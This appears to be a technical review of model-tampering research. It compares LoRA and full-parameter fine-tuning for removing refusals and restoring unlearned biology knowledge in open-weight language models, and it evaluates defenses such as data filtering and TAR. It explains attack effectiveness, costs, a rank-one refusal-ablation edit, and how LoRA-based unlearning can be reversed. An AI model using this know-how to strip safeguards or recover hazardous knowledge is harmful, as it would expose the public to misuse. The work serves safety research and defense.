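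The two means appear to include the five defended models, and differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. But there is little room for large differences between the methods on the largest undefended models. For each of those with 7 or 8 billion weights, the malicious attacks scored 0.82 to 0.85 on average, and the highest-scoring attack reached 0.86 to 0.90.

### How many refusals are left

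A score of 0.85 falls short of 1 partly because some refusals survive and partly because the answers are imperfect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the proportions. Across the malicious attacks, it still refused 10% of requests on average, and its answers earned 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, those ratings become 0.955 and 0.938, and

(1 − 0.10) × (0.955 + 0.938) / 2 ≈ 0.85

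Remaining refusals account for about two thirds of the shortfall. If all of them disappeared, the score would be about 0.95.

Hossain and colleagues also read ten responses from each of several models before and after LoRA training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three of the ten requests before training and none afterwards. The post-trained Qwen3-4B gave five refusals and five incoherent replies before, and two refusals and one incoherent reply afterwards. LoRA evidently doesn't remove every refusal from every model, but ten responses are too few to estimate a rate, and the team did this only for LoRA.

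A model can also score low because its answers are poor. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The smaller model wrote worse answers when it complied. Comparing update classes on small models alone would therefore measure answer quality as much as refusals.

Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful requests, had opposite effects in two model families. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after tampering, below the 0.84 of its pretrained-only counterpart. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-trained versions tended to score higher than the pretrained ones, most clearly at 1 billion weights. They gave more specific and convincing harmful answers after tampering. These differences between models are several times larger than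 the average difference between LoRA and full-parameter training.

Larger models were no harder to attack. With LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. The larger models had only 30 trials each and 64 harmful examples, so the results probably understate what a more thorough attacker could do. Hossain and colleagues tested the larger models only with LoRA, so the results don't show whether full-parameter training would do better at that size.

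### Training data mattered more

Three other TamperBench attacks also use LoRA, with the same search over settings but different training data. Their mean scores were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76. Another attack, which uses full-parameter updates on different data, scored 0.76, 0.06 below the main full-parameter attack. Changing the data therefore moved the mean by up to 0.08 with LoRA and by 0.06 with full-parameter training, while switching between the two methods with data from the same source moved it by 0.01.

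A LoRA attack had the highest of these means, 0.84, and was the strongest of the nine attacks on 14 of the 21 models. This doesn't show that LoRA removes refusals more completely. The like-for-like pair doesn't support that conclusion, and no full-parameter attack used the data that worked best. Full-parameter training might have done equally well with it.

More data can also strengthen the attack. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 LoRA trials on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples and another 70 with 3,000. The best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70 at similar levels of general ability. Allowing two other optimizers did not produce a stronger attack. An attacker with limited time would therefore probably gain more from working on the data than from switching from LoRA to full-parameter training.

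### Damage to general ability

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit on lost ability and chose the full-parameter run with the highest StrongREJECT score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. The limit would have required at least about 53%. Guessing would score around 10%, since most of the test's questions have ten possible answers. The tampered model still earned a high score for harmfulness.

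Formatting may explain part of this drop, since a model can be marked wrong for writing out the right answer without its letter. Hossain and colleagues found that this accounted for about 8 percentage points of the loss in one defended model. Even if it accounted for as many points in Qwen3-8B, most of the drop would remain.

Indirect evidence suggests that LoRA does less damage than full-parameter fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper reports a second heavy loss, about 22 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, from an attack that also updates all the weights. In the 70-trial LoRA experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the highest-scoring runs had moderate drops in MMLU-Pro. However, that experiment used a different model and fewer harmful examples, and the runs with 3,000 examples suggested that a larger dataset may reduce ability more, even with LoRA. LoRA also lowered the quality of written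 answers in the small Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested.

The near-equal scores of 0.82 and 0.81 don't show that the two methods are equally likely to damage a model's abilities, because the selection rule excludes the damaged models. If only one full-parameter setting in ten kept the model within the limit, 40 independent trials would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one acceptable run (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Someone with time for only one run would have a 10% chance. The share of trials that stay within the limit would be a better measure of how easily each method damages a model than the score of the best acceptable run.

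MMLU-Pro also covers only part of what a model can do. Hossain and colleagues compared it with other tests across 48 combinations of model and attack. In the 28 cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores also fell on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one of the two coding tests, each in at least 79% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, showed no clear relationship with MMLU-Pro scores. A tampered model could therefore pass the 10% rule despite losing much of the ability that matters for biological misuse, or fail the rule and still have that ability.

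Studies of training in the opposite direction, toward refusal, give some further evidence that LoRA does less damage. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models solved problems well but refused too little. Full-parameter safety training made them much safer, as measured by StrongREJECT scores, but less accurate at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original, and the 7-billion-weight model even improved on several tasks. The paper compares checkpoints from every pass through the training data, so the result doesn't depend on when training stopped.

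*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favors LoRA for safety training. It tests two ways of teaching refusal, one that imitates safe answers and one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The LoRA models were trained only on safety examples, while the full-parameter models were trained either on safety examples alone or on a mix of safety and general examples, so only the safety-only runs compare LoRA and full-parameter training directly.

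These results also apply to attacks, though less confidently. Training a model to refuse and training it to comply both change whether it uses abilities it already has, so a restricted update plausibly does less damage in either case. But a reasoning model that learns to refuse may also start to show less working on harder questions, which would lower its accuracy for a reason that doesn't apply to training it to comply.

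### Accidental loss of safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. TamperBench tests this with 1,350 passages from books, once with full-parameter updates and once with LoRA. Hossain and colleagues found that both methods raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness score averaged 0.35 across the two methods, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

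However, the 0.35 figure is the worst of 40 attempts, because the search looked for the most harmful outcome even when the data were harmless. An ordinary business would choose settings that served its own purpose, so it should not expect a result that high. The figure is closer to an upper estimate of what could happen by accident, or to what a patient attacker could do with harmless data.

*SaLoRA* (2025) shows the same kind of loss with LoRA and two of its variants, DoRA and PiSSA, in four chat models. Before fine-tuning, the rate of harmful responses was 0% for both Llama 2 models, 1.4% for Llama 3.1 and 47.8% for Mistral. Fine-tuning on data without harmful content raised the rate for all four, so limiting the rank of the update evidently doesn't protect refusals by itself. Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues' method for correcting a LoRA update after training, still left rates of roughly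 7% to 16% in the Llama models and 63% to 67% in Mistral. A modified form of LoRA designed to preserve safety kept the rates near their starting values.

The clearest case in which LoRA did worse comes from models that accept images as well as text. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared full-parameter and LoRA versions of LLaVA, one such model, built by further training the language model Vicuna. Both versions in each pair were trained on the same data, and the training was not meant to remove refusals. The team tested the language part on text alone, using the harmful instructions in AdvBench and 200 unsafe questions from XSTest. They also repeated AdvBench with a short addition to each prompt that encourages the model to agree. They counted a response as compliance if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

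The training data turned out to include at least 247 harmful samples, which a classifier had flagged. Zong and colleagues removed them and trained all four models again. The table gives compliance in percent, followed by a helpfulness score that averages two tests of general ability:

| Model and training | AdvBench | AdvBench with addition | XSTest, unsafe questions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
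| Vicuna 7B, before | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA 7B, full-parameter | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 10.6 | 82.3 | 31.0 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA 7B, full-parameter, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0 | 76.0 | 21.5 | 49.6 |
| Vicuna 13B, before | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| LLaVA 13B, full-parameter | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA | 4.4 | 82.7 | 14.5 | 53.6 |
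| LLaVA 13B, full-parameter, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA, cleaned data | 1.0 | 63.3 | 10.5 | 54.4 |

With the original data, the LoRA version complied more often than the fully fine-tuned version in all six comparisons (two model sizes and three tests), but with cleaned data it did so in only three. Zong and colleagues conclude that LoRA learns more from a small number of examples, so a few harmful ones can overwrite more of the earlier safety training. The less consistent results with cleaned data support this explanation.

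The gap did not close on XSTest, where the cleaned 13-billion-weight LoRA model still complied with 10.5% of the unsafe questions (21) and the full-parameter model with 6.5% (13). Chance could easily produce a difference of eight questions. It could also explain the XSTest gaps before cleaning, which were only nine questions each. The agreement among the six comparisons and the difference of more than eight points for the larger model on AdvBench with the added text are stronger evidence.

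Cleaning the training data didn't bring the models from either method back to Vicuna's level of safety. At 7 billion weights, both methods more than doubled compliance on XSTest's unsafe questions from 9.5%. Part of the increase was a general shift toward compliance, as the models also answered more of XSTest's safe questions, which only sound dangerous. Compliance on those rose from 74% before training to 83% with full-parameter training and 88% with LoRA. Some harmful samples may also have escaped the classifier.

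These models also give some reason to doubt that LoRA damages general ability less. The LoRA version scored lower on helpfulness in all four pairs, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The differences are small, and a vision-language model trains on far more data than a typical attack uses, but the pattern is the opposite of the one found in safety training.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The proportion of harmful data probably explains much of the disagreement. In TamperBench's main attacks, all of the training examples are harmful. That is enough for both types of fine-tuning to reduce refusals to near the lowest level the attacks reach, so a difference in how quickly they learn no longer shows. In the LLaVA data, harmful samples were a small part of a large collection, so the method that learned them more readily produced a less safe model.

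A weaker version of the TamperBench attack fits this explanation. When Hossain and colleagues limited LoRA to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 instead of the 0.81 it reached in the main attack, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.39 instead of 0.83. These scores are low enough that a difference between full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA could appear. The experiment can't show which would score higher, because it used only LoRA. It also changed the number of steps and the share of harmful data together, so their effects can't be separated.

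Training settings could also explain this pattern, even if LoRA has no special ability to learn from rare examples. TamperBench searched for good settings for each method separately, whereas each LLaVA model was trained with a single recipe. LoRA recipes usually have a higher learning rate, so each example, including the harmful ones, changes the model more. If that was the cause, full-parameter fine-tuning at a higher rate might have removed as much safety. Cleaning the data would close the gap under either explanation, so the result doesn't show which one is right.

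How compliance was counted is a less likely cause, because the LoRA and full-parameter versions had similar helpfulness scores. A search for refusal phrases could count nonsense from a badly damaged LoRA model as compliance, but a model that often wrote nonsense should have scored much lower on helpfulness. The starting model may matter more. With the short addition to the prompt, Vicuna already complied with 50% to 69% of AdvBench requests before any image training, so its refusals were easy to disturb.

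TamperBench is more relevant to a deliberate attacker, who can choose the data and try several settings, and its results give little reason to prefer either method for removing refusals. A business that fine-tunes on scraped or machine-written conversations is closer to the case Zong and colleagues studied, with a few unnoticed harmful samples and no search over settings. Switching the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model from LoRA to full-parameter training lowered compliance with XSTest's unsafe questions from 31% to 26.5%. Keeping LoRA and removing the flagged samples lowered it to 21.5%.

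## When is a low-rank update enough?

A low-rank update is usually enough to remove refusals. In ordinary chat models, rank-one changes can switch off most of them. Low rank may also be enough to restore hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to unlearn, because most unlearning methods leave much of it in the weights. Teaching a model a subject it never learned is harder for LoRA. Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that full-parameter updates gain an advantage as the amount of new material grows. This can't be confirmed from the main study of models with filtered training data, because it averages results from the two kinds of update.

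### One direction, one rank

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, and each layer adds to their values. A direction is a particular pattern across these numbers, and the activations can contain more or less of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction whose strength differs between harmful and harmless requests and on which refusal largely depends. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, while adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to one of Google's Gemma models to list the health benefits of yoga.

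The same effect is possible through a change to the weights, and the change has the lowest rank there is. Suppose that W is a matrix whose output goes into these activations, so that an input x produces the output Wx. Write the refusal direction as u, a column of numbers scaled to length 1. The amount of u in the output is the single number uᵀWx. Taking that amount away leaves

Wx − u(uᵀWx) = (W − u(uᵀW))x

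so the new matrix is

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

The change, −u(uᵀW), is a column multiplied by a row. Each of its columns is a multiple of u, so it has rank one. If u pointed along a single output coordinate, for instance, the change would set the corresponding row of W to zero and leave the others unchanged.

A LoRA update of rank 1 has exactly this form, with B equal to −u, A equal to uᵀW and the scaling factor set to 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B and A together hold 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth of what a rank-16 adapter holds. Arditi and colleagues' edit also changes the table that first converts tokens into numbers. LoRA users rarely adapt that table, so an ordinary LoRA could only approximate the edit, however high its rank.

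How much refusal disappears depends on the model. Arditi and colleagues tested six of them on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
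|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Someone who runs a model privately can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is more relevant to misuse. Even in that column, 20% to 39% of attempts on the Llama 2 models failed. Some of those failures may be weak answers rather than refusals, because an attempt succeeded only if the classifier judged the content harmful.

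### Refusals that one direction misses

Later work suggests that "a single direction" is too simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline. Some of the requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person. In a Gemma model, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

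When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety sets. These remaining refusals would matter little to an attacker. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 request sets suppressed refusals broadly in all three models they tested.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two other complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. An attack on refusals can therefore leave the model's ability to recognize harm intact.

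None of this requires a high-rank update. Removing k directions from a matrix's output takes an update of rank at most k, so a rank-16 adapter on that matrix can remove up to 16.

In the 2024 paper *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment*, Wei, Huang and colleagues isolated the parts of Llama 2 chat models' weights that mattered for safety but not for general usefulness. These came to about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% when they counted ranks. Removing them weakened safety and had little effect on other abilities. For a matrix 4,096 wide, 2.5% of the ranks is about 100, far more than the one direction in Arditi and colleagues' account. The two figures measure different things, because Wei and colleagues were looking for everything that contributes to safety, while an attacker needs only a change that disables it.

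### Installing refusals with LoRA

A very low rank can also be enough for the reverse of the attack, teaching a model to refuse. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter model. Adapters on the feed-forward layers alone did about as well as adapters on both the feed-forward and attention layers, and adapting only 16 middle layers was often enough.

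Full-parameter training on refusals changed the same model in many more directions. The paper reports that the stable rank, which estimates how many directions carry a substantial part of a change, was about 40 to 100 for most layers. LoRA reached comparable safety at rank 1, so most of those directions can't have been necessary. The rank of a full-parameter update is therefore a poor guide to the rank a task needs.

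The paper also offers a theory, based on a simplified linear model, in which LoRA can learn a new task well only if its rank is about as large as the number of independent directions the task requires. Extra rank weakens the old ability, but less so when that ability itself uses many directions. This would explain why LoRA protects reasoning. The theory also predicts less protection for simpler abilities, and the paper reports that LoRA lost its advantage when the starting model was an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

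*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found a clear advantage for LoRA on just such models. The table shows results after training on safety data only. Jailbreak success is the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and both measures are in percent:

| Model and training | Jailbreak success: before | Full-parameter | LoRA | MMLU: before | Full-parameter | LoRA |
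|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitating refusals | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 70.43 | 67.22 | 69.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating refusals | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 54.48 | 9.34 | 53.49 |
| Mistral 7B, imitating refusals | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 56.81 | 6.25 | 53.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, preference pairs | 40.05 | 15.95 | 29.40 | 70.43 | 69.98 | 70.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference pairs | 18.30 | 6.45 | 11.15 | 54.48 | 11.83 | 54.40 |
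| Mistral 7B, preference pairs | 56.70 | 0.05 | 40.00 | 56.81 | 0.16 | 55.12 |

Full-parameter training produced lower jailbreak rates in every row, but some of those models had stopped answering. MMLU has four choices per question, so a score of 9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also saw the models refusing harmless requests. Qwen was the exception, as its MMLU score held up under full-parameter training, although its mathematics score fell from 71.2 to 60.4 when it learned by imitation.

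Whether LoRA suffices also depends on the training method. Training by imitation removed most of the vulnerability to jailbreaks, but training on pairs of better and worse answers left Mistral complying with 40% of the requests. Other settings might have closed that gap, but LoRA evidently does not install refusals with every training method.

### From existence to trained attacks

Arditi and colleagues' result shows that limiting an attacker to low-rank updates would not protect these models' refusals, because rank-one updates can remove them. A full-parameter attacker can use the same updates.

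The result does not show that training would find them. A LoRA attack follows the gradient of a loss on example answers, and that loss has no term for the refusal direction. The evidence that training works is experimental, mainly the near-equal scores that Hossain and colleagues found for the two update classes. A successful LoRA attack may also have worked without removing this direction, because any change that makes the compliant answers more likely lowers the loss.

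Even if changing a small region of the model is enough to remove its safeguards, protecting that region may not prevent an attack, because changes elsewhere may also work. Wei and colleagues restricted changes within the regions they had identified as critical for safety, and fine-tuning could still remove the refusals.

The 13 models also had ordinary refusal training. A developer might instead train a model so that refusal depends on many directions, or so that removing those directions ruins the model's answers. The rank of the update could then matter, and we could not tell this from the results for undefended models.

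### How much can LoRA teach a model?

An update that teaches a subject has to store facts, so the number of trained weights may matter more than it does for refusals.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning in programming and mathematics, training Llama 2 models on either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. At commonly used ranks, LoRA fell well short of full-parameter training in the target subject but preserved more of the models' other abilities. Raising the rank to 256 largely closed the gap for the question-and-answer data but not for the unstructured text.

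"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also reports that full-parameter training made changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings, and suggests that this may explain the gap in test scores. The refusal results are a reason for caution about that explanation, because full-parameter training made high-rank changes there too, even though a rank-1 update was enough for the task. The gap in test scores is better evidence that LoRA learned less than the difference in rank is.

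In the 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab looked for conditions under which LoRA performs as well as full-parameter training. With Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, it did so on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked solutions. It worked best with adapters on all layers, including the feed-forward ones, and its learning rate had to be tuned separately. LoRA did worse than full-parameter training when the dataset contained more information than the adapters could store, and sometimes when batches were large. In reinforcement learning, where each attempt gives the model only a little information, LoRA matched full-parameter training even at rank 1.

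Attacks on refusals fall well within these limits, with datasets that range from 51 examples in Dombrowski and colleagues' work to several thousand in others. Teaching a model a scientific field might exceed them. Full-parameter fine-tuning should therefore give attackers an advantage when a model lacks a large body of knowledge, but little or none when the model still has the knowledge and the safeguard only suppresses it.

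### Suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published defended model, which gave them 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on each model, including five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

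The original model scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP. The table gives the best version from seven of the methods:

| Unlearning method | How it changed the weights | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | LoRA, rank 256 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU (Li and colleagues' method) | three layers, no LoRA | 26% | 34% | 57% |
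| RMU with adversarial training | three layers, no LoRA | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | all layers, no LoRA | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | LoRA, rank 64 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | LoRA, rank 16 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | four layers, no LoRA | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Prompt attacks recovered little of the knowledge, which could have led a developer to believe it was gone. Tampering restored each of these models to a score of at least 57%. The model trained with the eighth method, TAR, scored 36% after tampering, but it had lost much of its fluency. The gradient-difference model had also lost much of its fluency, and it did not resist tampering.

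A single training step gives the clearest sign that the knowledge had survived. Che and colleagues ran one full-parameter step on 64 passages from biology papers chosen to be non-hazardous, and WMDP scores rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The batch contained at most 32,768 tokens and was supposed to exclude hazardous material, so the step can hardly have taught the model the answers and must instead have undone whatever was suppressing them.

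The one-step full-parameter attack does not show that full-parameter training is faster than LoRA, because no LoRA attack was stopped after one step. The LoRA attacks ran for 16 or 50 steps, and the full-parameter attacks for 1 to 25. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes longer runs with 400 examples.) There were four attacks of each type, which differed in data, batch size and length, so averaging over each type would mix those differences with the effect of the update type.

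The variation between models is more informative. When Che and colleagues grouped attacks by which models they succeeded against, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on activations. Full-parameter attacks also differed considerably from one another. A model that resisted one type of fine-tuning might therefore be vulnerable to the other, even though all 65 models derive from the same original. Some of this variation must come from the data and training settings, so the grouping can't show how much is due to rank. The stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

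One reason to expect LoRA to work against some of these methods is that any unlearning done with LoRA can be reversed by an update of the same rank. If a developer unlearns by adding a rank-16 update BA, then subtracting BA, which is also a rank-16 update, restores the original model exactly. An attacker without the original weights wouldn't know BA, and training might not find it. The circuit-breaking model, which had the best balance of unlearning and general ability before Che and colleagues attacked it, was unlearned with LoRA, so a low-rank reversal exists for it.

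The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own biology evaluation on the same models, and WMDP gains from tampering did not strongly predict the results.

### Absent knowledge

Filtering the training data should leave a different kind of gap, which the attacker has to fill with new material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their 6.9-billion-weight models on 24,453 documents related to biological threats, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Each step covered roughly as much text as the single step in Che and colleagues' experiment.

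O'Brien and colleagues first had to address a weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, and three language models all answered the same 405 correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405, leaving 868. They also made a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the choices side by side.

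| Model, before any attack | All biology questions | 868 harder-to-guess questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

Scores on the full set overstate what the filtered models know, because so many of its questions give away the answer. On the version that hides the answer choices, the models scored at about chance.

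The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier defenses added after pretraining had achieved, according to O'Brien and colleagues. They also tested more directly whether knowledge was absent or only suppressed, by fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no special biology content. If training on unrelated text restores an ability, the model must already have had it. Circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, quickly stopped working under this training, while the filtered models' scores did not improve.

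This makes fine-tuning on unrelated text a useful check for a developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model. If the knowledge returns, it was still in the model, but a model that passes could also retain knowledge that only a more targeted attack would recover.

The study was also a weaker test of the prediction about update classes than it could have been. O'Brien and colleagues made two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs, then reported the average of all four with a band for the spread. If full-parameter training had recovered 12 points and LoRA 4, for example, the average would be 8, a third less than the stronger attack's result. The average supports the claim that filtering holds up better than unlearning, but it can't show whether full-parameter training teaches a filtered model more than LoRA does.

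A rough calculation suggests that LoRA's limited capacity might not matter much at this scale. Rank-16 adapters on all the linear layers of a model of this design would have about 33.6 million trained parameters. Schulman and colleagues use estimates of about two bits of storage per trained parameter and about one bit of information per token of text. By those estimates, the adapters could hold 67 million bits, while the attack documents contain about 150 million. Rank-64 adapters could hold 268 million, more than the whole collection contains. A multiple-choice test covers only a fraction of those documents, so even rank 16 might be enough to pass it. However, training may not use the adapters' capacity efficiently, and an attacker who wanted real expertise would need much more than the test covers. Biderman and colleagues saw a lasting gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning with about 65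 times as many tokens.

The training data may cost an attacker more than the training, whichever type of update they choose. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 building the WMDP datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues, who used WMDP's ready-made documents, think good training data could become the main obstacle for an attacker, costing perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and requiring expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute.

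O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data also protects refusals by fine-tuning two 1.7-billion-parameter models from earlier work on harmful answers. One of the models had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning, it was only slightly more resistant than the model trained on unfiltered data.

An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to teach the model anything, since filtered models can use facts supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but none of the defended models O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a relevant abstract in the prompt. The update then only has to undo the suppression, because the prompt supplies the facts.

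## Do defenses built against full-parameter attacks hold against LoRA?

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-studied defense of this kind, does not hold reliably against LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to train models to resist simulated full-parameter attacks. In their biology tests, most full-parameter attacks failed to restore the suppressed knowledge, but two LoRA attacks restored most of it. LoRA attacks were only partly successful in chemistry and cybersecurity. Some full-parameter attacks succeeded, so TAR is also weak against changes of method other than switching to LoRA.

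### How TAR works

TAR is a form of adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model during training and adjusts it to resist. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They restricted knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a separate version for each, and made another version to protect refusals.

The method starts with a safeguard that need not resist tampering. The versions that restrict hazardous knowledge use a form of unlearning called Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model until its activations on hazardous text match those vectors instead of carrying their normal content. Training on harmless text at the same time preserves other abilities. On WMDP's biology questions, Random Mapping alone lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on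 average.

TAR then trains the model to keep the safeguard under attack. Write θ for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. The training looks for the θ that minimizes

λ₁ × (average of L₁(attack(θ)) over the training attacks) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ is high when the attack has succeeded. L₂ is high when the model, before any attack, has lost ordinary abilities or its activations on harmless text have moved away from their earlier values. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Each round of training goes as follows:

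1. The software copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on text that an attacker might use.
2. At intervals during the attack, such as every four steps, it measures L₁ on hazardous text that the attack did not use, and computes the gradient. One simulated attack therefore stands in for attacks of many lengths.
3. It computes the gradient of L₂ for the unattacked model on harmless text.
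4. It uses both gradients to change the original weights, and discards the attacked copy.

The knowledge versions went through 750 rounds of simulated attack with 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps in total. Longer simulated attacks made the resistance last longer, but Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 64 steps to limit the computation.

In step 2, TAR approximates the gradient by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. An exact gradient would have to account for how a small change in the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. For example, suppose the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. If lowering the weight at 0.53 would reduce L₁, TAR lowers the original weight from 0.50, without calculating how that change would alter the attack.

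For L₁, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked model to have high entropy, which means spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. They didn't simply maximize the attacker's loss because models trained that way learned to produce an enormous loss in the first few steps of the attack, after which the loss fell again. In one test attack of 1,000 steps on a model trained for high entropy, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.09% (e⁻⁷). For the refusal version, L₁ is lower the more the attacked model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

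This protection reduces general ability. On the parts of MMLU unrelated to the restricted field, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biology version, and by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields. The models could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. When TAR does stop an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this loss as the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that it would also affect an innocent user whose data happened to include restricted material.

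### The attacks in training and testing

The average in the formula covers only the attacks that a developer chooses to simulate. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated 21, all of which updated every weight. LoRA appeared only in the tests, and rarely:

| Safeguard | Training attacks | Of which LoRA | Test attacks | Of which LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 6 | 0 | 26 | 2 |
| Chemistry knowledge | 6 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
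| Cybersecurity knowledge | 6 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Refusals | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The tests were demanding in other ways. The attacks on the knowledge versions ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the attacks simulated during TAR's training, and varied the training text, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Two of the biology attacks used texts that were not used in TAR's training. The biology version averaged 35.2% on WMDP across all 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model.

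The refusal version was tested against only five attacks, all of them full-parameter, so its results provide no evidence about LoRA. It resisted even those attacks only modestly. After them, its average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before the attacks, it was less safe than the ordinary model, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

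### What LoRA recovered

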